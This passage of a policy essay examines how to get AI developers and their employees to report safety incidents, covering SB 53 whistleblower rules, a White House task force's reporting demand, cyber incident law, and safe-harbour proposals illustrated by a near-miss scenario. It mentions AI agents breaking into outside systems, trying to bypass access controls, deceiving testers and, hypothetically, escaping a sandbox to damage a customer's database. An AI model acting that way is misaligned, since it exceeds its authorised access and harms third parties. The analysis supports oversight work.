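The sample includes only people who spoke up, mostly famous ones, so it can't show what would persuade employees who stay silent. The low figure for anonymity is especially doubtful, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. The low figure for money is also weak evidence against paying rewards, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have rewarded them. Beri and Baker base their view that rewards encourage reporting on other research.

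Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. SB 53 addresses both points by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers not accused in them. A company that uses the channel well can learn of a failure in time to report it itself.

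SB 53 also bans retaliation. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which could exclude an engineer who merely noticed a problem. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

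The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer broke SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise the second test because it uses the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The narrow definition of an incident can further limit protection, because an employee who discloses an event the developer had no duty to report is not exposing a failure to report. That employee may have no protection unless the danger was catastrophic.

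Mätzler notes that the AI Office also has a whistleblower tool. But SB 53's special protections cover reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. They would not cover a safety researcher in San Francisco who wrote to the AI Office in Brussels.

Beri and Baker recommend a well-staffed office that accepts anonymous tips, advises people who are unsure whether a rule has been broken, and pays whistleblowers a share of any fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent, and they suggest more for AI unless the fines are very large. SB 53 offers no reward, but if it paid 10 to 30 percent of its maximum fine, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000.

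Sayidali and colleagues report that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in company equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A reward equal to California's maximum fine would have replaced only about half of that equity. Beri and Baker also advise keeping rewards below the fine, so that an employee and a company can't profit by staging a violation together.

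## Protection for AI developers that report

Rewards for employees make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, whereas a safe harbour would make it less risky to report. The state and EU laws give developers little protection beyond keeping their reports confidential. The federal government has no general law on AI incidents. In the autumn of 2026 it told developers that they must report, and a month later it urged agencies to be lenient with companies that came forward.

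### A federal demand with no stated penalty

The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its job is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

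On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications its model had submitted. The task force responded the next day that developers had to disclose and correct such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relayed Axios's reporting. A week later, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

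A White House statement cannot ordinarily create a duty that courts will enforce against a private company. That takes a statute, a regulation made under one, or a contract. Stan reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15, and that President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, might provide the authority for a reporting duty. In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order under it that made developers report large training runs and safety test results, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

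A company commits a crime if it knowingly makes a false statement to federal officials on an important point, even if it had no duty to answer. A developer could therefore face prosecution for responding to the October demand with a misleading account, even though ignoring the demand may break no federal law.

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). It will matter who else sees those warnings. The task force has one subcommittee on incident reporting and another on law enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). In aviation, NASA took over collecting reports because people distrusted reporting to the agency that enforced the rules.

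Hoefer reported that on October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The guidance covers events far below the thresholds in state law, including some that affect nobody outside the developer. But voluntary guidance cannot protect a developer from lawsuits, and a plaintiff might cite it to show what a careful company would have done. A developer that follows it could end up with better records of its failures but no assurance about who may use them.

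### The November call for leniency

The task force met again on November 12 and urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS.

Accounts differ on whom this would help. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes relief for AI companies. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) goes further, describing leniency for companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. But a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), describes two separate discussions, one about national standards for developers to report safety incidents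 and another about getting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The Reuters version is more likely to be right, because it draws on a statement from an administration spokesperson and CSIS also describes relief for companies that suffer attacks. If so, Hugging Face would have benefited in July, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have. OpenAI could argue that it was a victim too, because its agents also compromised parts of its own research systems.

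The promise is vague even for companies that clearly qualify. "Flexibility" might mean that an agency never penalises a reported incident, or only that it waits a year. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil fine, so a company that reported in exchange for a one-year pause could still be fined after the pause ends. The relief also concerns cybersecurity, so a report that a model deceived its testers without entering anyone's computers might get no leniency. The task force can only advise the agencies, and EconoTimes points out that Reuters described options under discussion, not a new rule or legal protection.

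### What regulators cannot waive

A lenient regulator cannot stop customers, hacked companies, shareholders or state attorneys general from suing. California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting. The EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic would also continue whatever American agencies decided. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the US administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety only a month earlier. Developers could therefore face more lawsuits even as regulators become more lenient.

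Leniency from regulators can lead a developer to report, provided that the report stays out of plaintiffs' hands. To apply the reporting inequality, take the earlier invented figures of 30 for lawsuits and reputation (L), 12 for scrutiny (K) and a 20 percent chance of detection (p), and assume that federal law sets no fine for silence. The expected loss from staying silent is then 0.2 × 42, or 8.4. Without relief, the developer would not report even if the report were certain to stay confidential, because the loss from scrutiny alone would be 12. If regulators promise not to scrutinize developers that report, that 12 disappears and only the risk of a leak remains. The developer then gains by reporting only if the chance of a leak (q) is below 28 percent, since 0.28 × 30 is 8.4.

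### Cyber law protects the report but not the facts

Congress has already legislated this kind of protection for victims of hacking. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), a business lobby, said this reporting would be on a "confidential and protected basis". Companies were still waiting for the detailed rules in September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

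The statute gives a company that reports several protections:

- Nobody can sue the company merely for filing the report.
- Neither side in a lawsuit can use the report as evidence or demand a copy. This also applies to drafts and other records that the company made solely to prepare the report.
- Federal, state and local authorities generally cannot regulate or punish the company using information they got only from the report.
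- The report is exempt from public-records laws, and filing it does not waive legal privilege.
- CISA must anonymise the victim when it shares what it learned with the public or other companies.

If a power company reports that intruders entered through an unrepaired server, a customer who lost electricity cannot obtain the report, but can demand the server's logs and the emails in which engineers discussed the missing repair. The statute distinguishes the company's protected account from the underlying evidence more explicitly than the rules on bank examinations and airline disclosures do.

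A company is better off reporting an incident before CISA asks about it. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, it can request information and then issue a subpoena, and it may share what it obtains by subpoena with prosecutors and regulators.

Unlike the November recommendation, the statute binds state governments. But it could not simply be extended to AI developers, because Congress wrote it for companies reporting attacks on their own systems, not for developers whose agents break into someone else's. The statute also leaves other disclosure duties in place. In 2022, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the SEC's proposed public disclosure rule conflicted with the new confidential channel. The SEC adopted a version of the rule in 2023, so a listed company may have to announce an incident days after reporting it in confidence.

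An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address a hacker used. It lapsed for several weeks in 2025, and EconoTimes reported that it is due to lapse again on December 11, 2026. Information that companies share before a lapse stays protected, but repeated deadlines make it hard for them to base a permanent reporting process on the law.

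### Competing meanings of "safe harbour"

Proposals to protect AI developers that report go back to 2024, when Noam Kolt and colleagues published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The paper proposed that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, so that each could respond to risks that only the developer would otherwise know about. Much of the later debate has been about what developers should get in return for reporting.

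In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim drew on nine reporting systems from other safety-critical industries. They found that designers must decide what the system is for, who reports to whom, which events count, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. They considered whether the body that receives reports should also be a regulator.

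Later proposals answer these questions so differently that "safe harbour" can mean almost opposite things. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the governor in 2025, favoured a safe harbour for outside researchers, whom a developer might otherwise ban or sue for testing its models. It recommended requiring developers to report harmful events and combining their reports with voluntary ones from users.

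The RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits. If a doctor or lawyer used an AI product on a client's behalf and the product made an error, the client could not sue a developer that had published the product's specifications and known weaknesses. The developer would lose this immunity if it was reckless, or if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure and somebody was harmed as a result. An earlier Senate bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have set up a voluntary federal database of AI incidents and near misses, but Congress did not pass it.

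| Scheme | What is disclosed | To whom | Protection | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident law of 2022 | Serious cyber incidents | CISA | Courts and regulators generally cannot use the report | Making CISA resort to a subpoena |
| November recommendation | Cyber vulnerabilities and incidents | Government | At least 12 months of leniency from regulators | Lack of good faith |
| California report | Flaws that outside researchers find | Developers and the public | Developers cannot punish the researchers | Testing in bad faith |
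| RISE Act | Specifications and known weaknesses | The public | Immunity from some clients' lawsuits | Recklessness or failure to update |

The RISE Act gives the strongest protection in the table, but in exchange for information of limited use to a supervisor. A developer could earn the immunity by publishing a list of its product's weaknesses, without reporting any near misses from its own testing. The bill also takes away claims from people the product has harmed, whereas the cyber law still lets people sue using other evidence.

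In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could spread warnings quickly among developers, but the warnings would not necessarily reach a supervisor.

GovAI proposed in September 2026 that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot seems wise because penalty reductions attracted few reports in pollution control. GovAI combined the safe harbours with a duty to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. This makes sense because a safe harbour does little for a developer that faces no penalty. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases and rules on which data developers must preserve.

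*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, pairs a conditional safe harbour with outside audits. Auditors would get secure access to a developer's non-public information to check its safety claims. They could then notice if a protected report left something out, which an office that receives reports usually cannot.

### A near miss, step by step

A scheme based on these models might have developers report serious incidents to their supervisor and near misses to a separate office with no power to punish them, much as pilots report to NASA. The first report would be due within 72 hours of when the developer knew, or should have known, of the event. A fuller account would follow within 30 days.

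Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model on software repairs. On March 1 an engineer notices that the test computers have had an open internet connection for six days, because someone copied a setting from an old project. A file on them contains a working password for a supplier's system. The logs show that an agent opened the file while looking for something else and finished its task without using the password. Nothing has gone wrong, but a slightly different agent might have entered the supplier's system.

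The engineer closes the connection that day. On March 2 the developer warns the supplier, which changes the password. On March 3 the developer sends the office a one-page report and gets back a dated receipt. By the end of the month it has found the same setting in four other projects, removed it, and sent the office a full explanation, and it keeps the logs. In September the office publishes a warning about copied network settings, alongside lessons from other near misses, without naming the developer, the supplier or the model.

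A year later, another of the developer's agents escapes through a connection that nobody had checked and damages a customer's database. The customer sues. Its lawyers cannot get the March report or its drafts, but they can get the network settings, the logs and the message in which the engineer first raised the alarm. They can also question the engineer under oath. So the customer can still show that the developer knew about the danger.

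The supervisor might also learn of the March event, perhaps from an employee, and propose a fine for unsafe testing. The developer would show its receipt, and the supervisor would waive the fine unless the developer had been reckless or had ignored an earlier near miss with the same cause. A reckless developer would lose the waiver, but still nobody could use its report against it. Reynard thought that only the second of these protections, the limit on using reports, was essential to an aviation reporting system.

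The developer would lose more protection the longer it waited to report. If it reported on March 20, it would lose the waiver. If it reported only after 30 days, or after a journalist or investigator had called, it would lose the waiver and courts could also use the report. Protection is reduced in steps because, under a single deadline, a developer that discovered on March 5 that it should have reported by March 4 would gain nothing by coming forward. The developer would lose all protection at once if its report falsely stated that no agent had opened the file, but it would lose none for an honest mistake that it corrected promptly.

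Near misses are easy to hide, so suppose that a developer that stays silent has only a 5 percent chance of being caught. If it reports, a 10 percent chance of a leak adds an expected cost of 3 and answering the office's questions costs 4, for a total of 7. If the law fines developers 100 for concealing a near miss, a developer that is caught loses 142 including the fine, so silence has an expected cost of 0.05 × 142, or 7.1, about the same as reporting. Without the fine, silence costs 2.1 and the developer stays silent. If auditors who read the logs raise the chance of detection to 20 percent, silence costs 28.4 with the fine and 8.4 without it, so the developer reports in either case.

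### Would this protect reckless developers?

A developer in the example could not escape the consequences of foolish risks by confessing, as critics of safe harbours fear, because recklessness ends the waiver and the underlying evidence stays available. A subtler danger is that lawyers could tell engineers to write about the open connection only in documents prepared solely for the office, and then refuse to hand those documents over. GovAI's idea of specifying what data developers must preserve would help, because a developer would have to keep its logs and ordinary engineering records whether or not it reported anything.

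The criticism is still partly right, because a supervisor that never sees the report may not know which logs to ask for, so some reckless developers will escape a penalty that an open report would have brought. The scheme is worthwhile if most of those reports would not have existed without protection. If developers would have sent them anyway, the public gives up enforcement and learns little in return. Nobody has measured this for AI, which is a good reason to run a pilot with an end date before making the protection permanent.

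Deciding who is reckless is also difficult. If the supervisor defines recklessness broadly, developers will doubt that the waiver protects them. If the definition is narrow, a company that left the same connection open five times could call each one an honest mistake. The rule on repeated causes reduces the problem because it does not require anyone to judge the developer's state of mind.

### Who would run it, and who would be told?

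The industry may end up running much of the system, since Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws. Such a body would probably understand the technology better than a new government office. But its members would be judging competitors whose mistakes resemble their own, and they would all have an interest in keeping embarrassing reports quiet. Moving the office into government would not be enough, because a government agency can also become too friendly with the firms it oversees, as the FAA did with Southwest Airlines.

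It would help to keep the office separate from both the developers and the supervisor, and to regularly audit a sample of its closed cases. The office could also publish how many reports it received, how many it never checked and how long fixes took. None of this fully solves the shortage of expertise, because the people best able to judge a frontier developer's report have often worked for such a developer or may want to.

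Confidentiality could also keep people in danger from hearing about it. The supplier in the example needed to change its password at once, so a lesson published in September would have been useless to it. Confidential reporting must therefore come with a duty to warn anyone directly affected. Someone still has to decide who counts as affected, and OpenAI initially left out the Australian health institute, whose access controls OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to bypass. A better rule would cover any outsider that has something to repair or investigate, whether or not the agent succeeded.

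Customers and the public would learn that copied network settings are dangerous, but they would still not know which developer had been careless, so they could not avoid that developer. Withholding the name is a reasonable trade-off for hearing about near misses. It is harder to defend once somebody has been hurt, which is why serious incidents in this scheme go to the supervisor and can still be published.

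There are so few frontier developers that readers may soon work out which one filed a report, even with the name removed. If the report mentions a feature that only two developers offer, a guess will be right half the time. The office can publish the lesson without the details of the incident, as in the example, but engineers at other developers may need those details to find the same fault. The office could give them a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement, but they work for the developer's rivals and are the people most likely to recognise whose system it was.

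Publishing reports in batches helps conceal who sent them only if several developers contribute to each batch. In a voluntary scheme, the first company to report would take the greatest risk because there would be no other companies' reports to publish with its own. Requiring every developer to report near misses would reduce that risk, because reporting would no longer make a company look unusually candid or careless.
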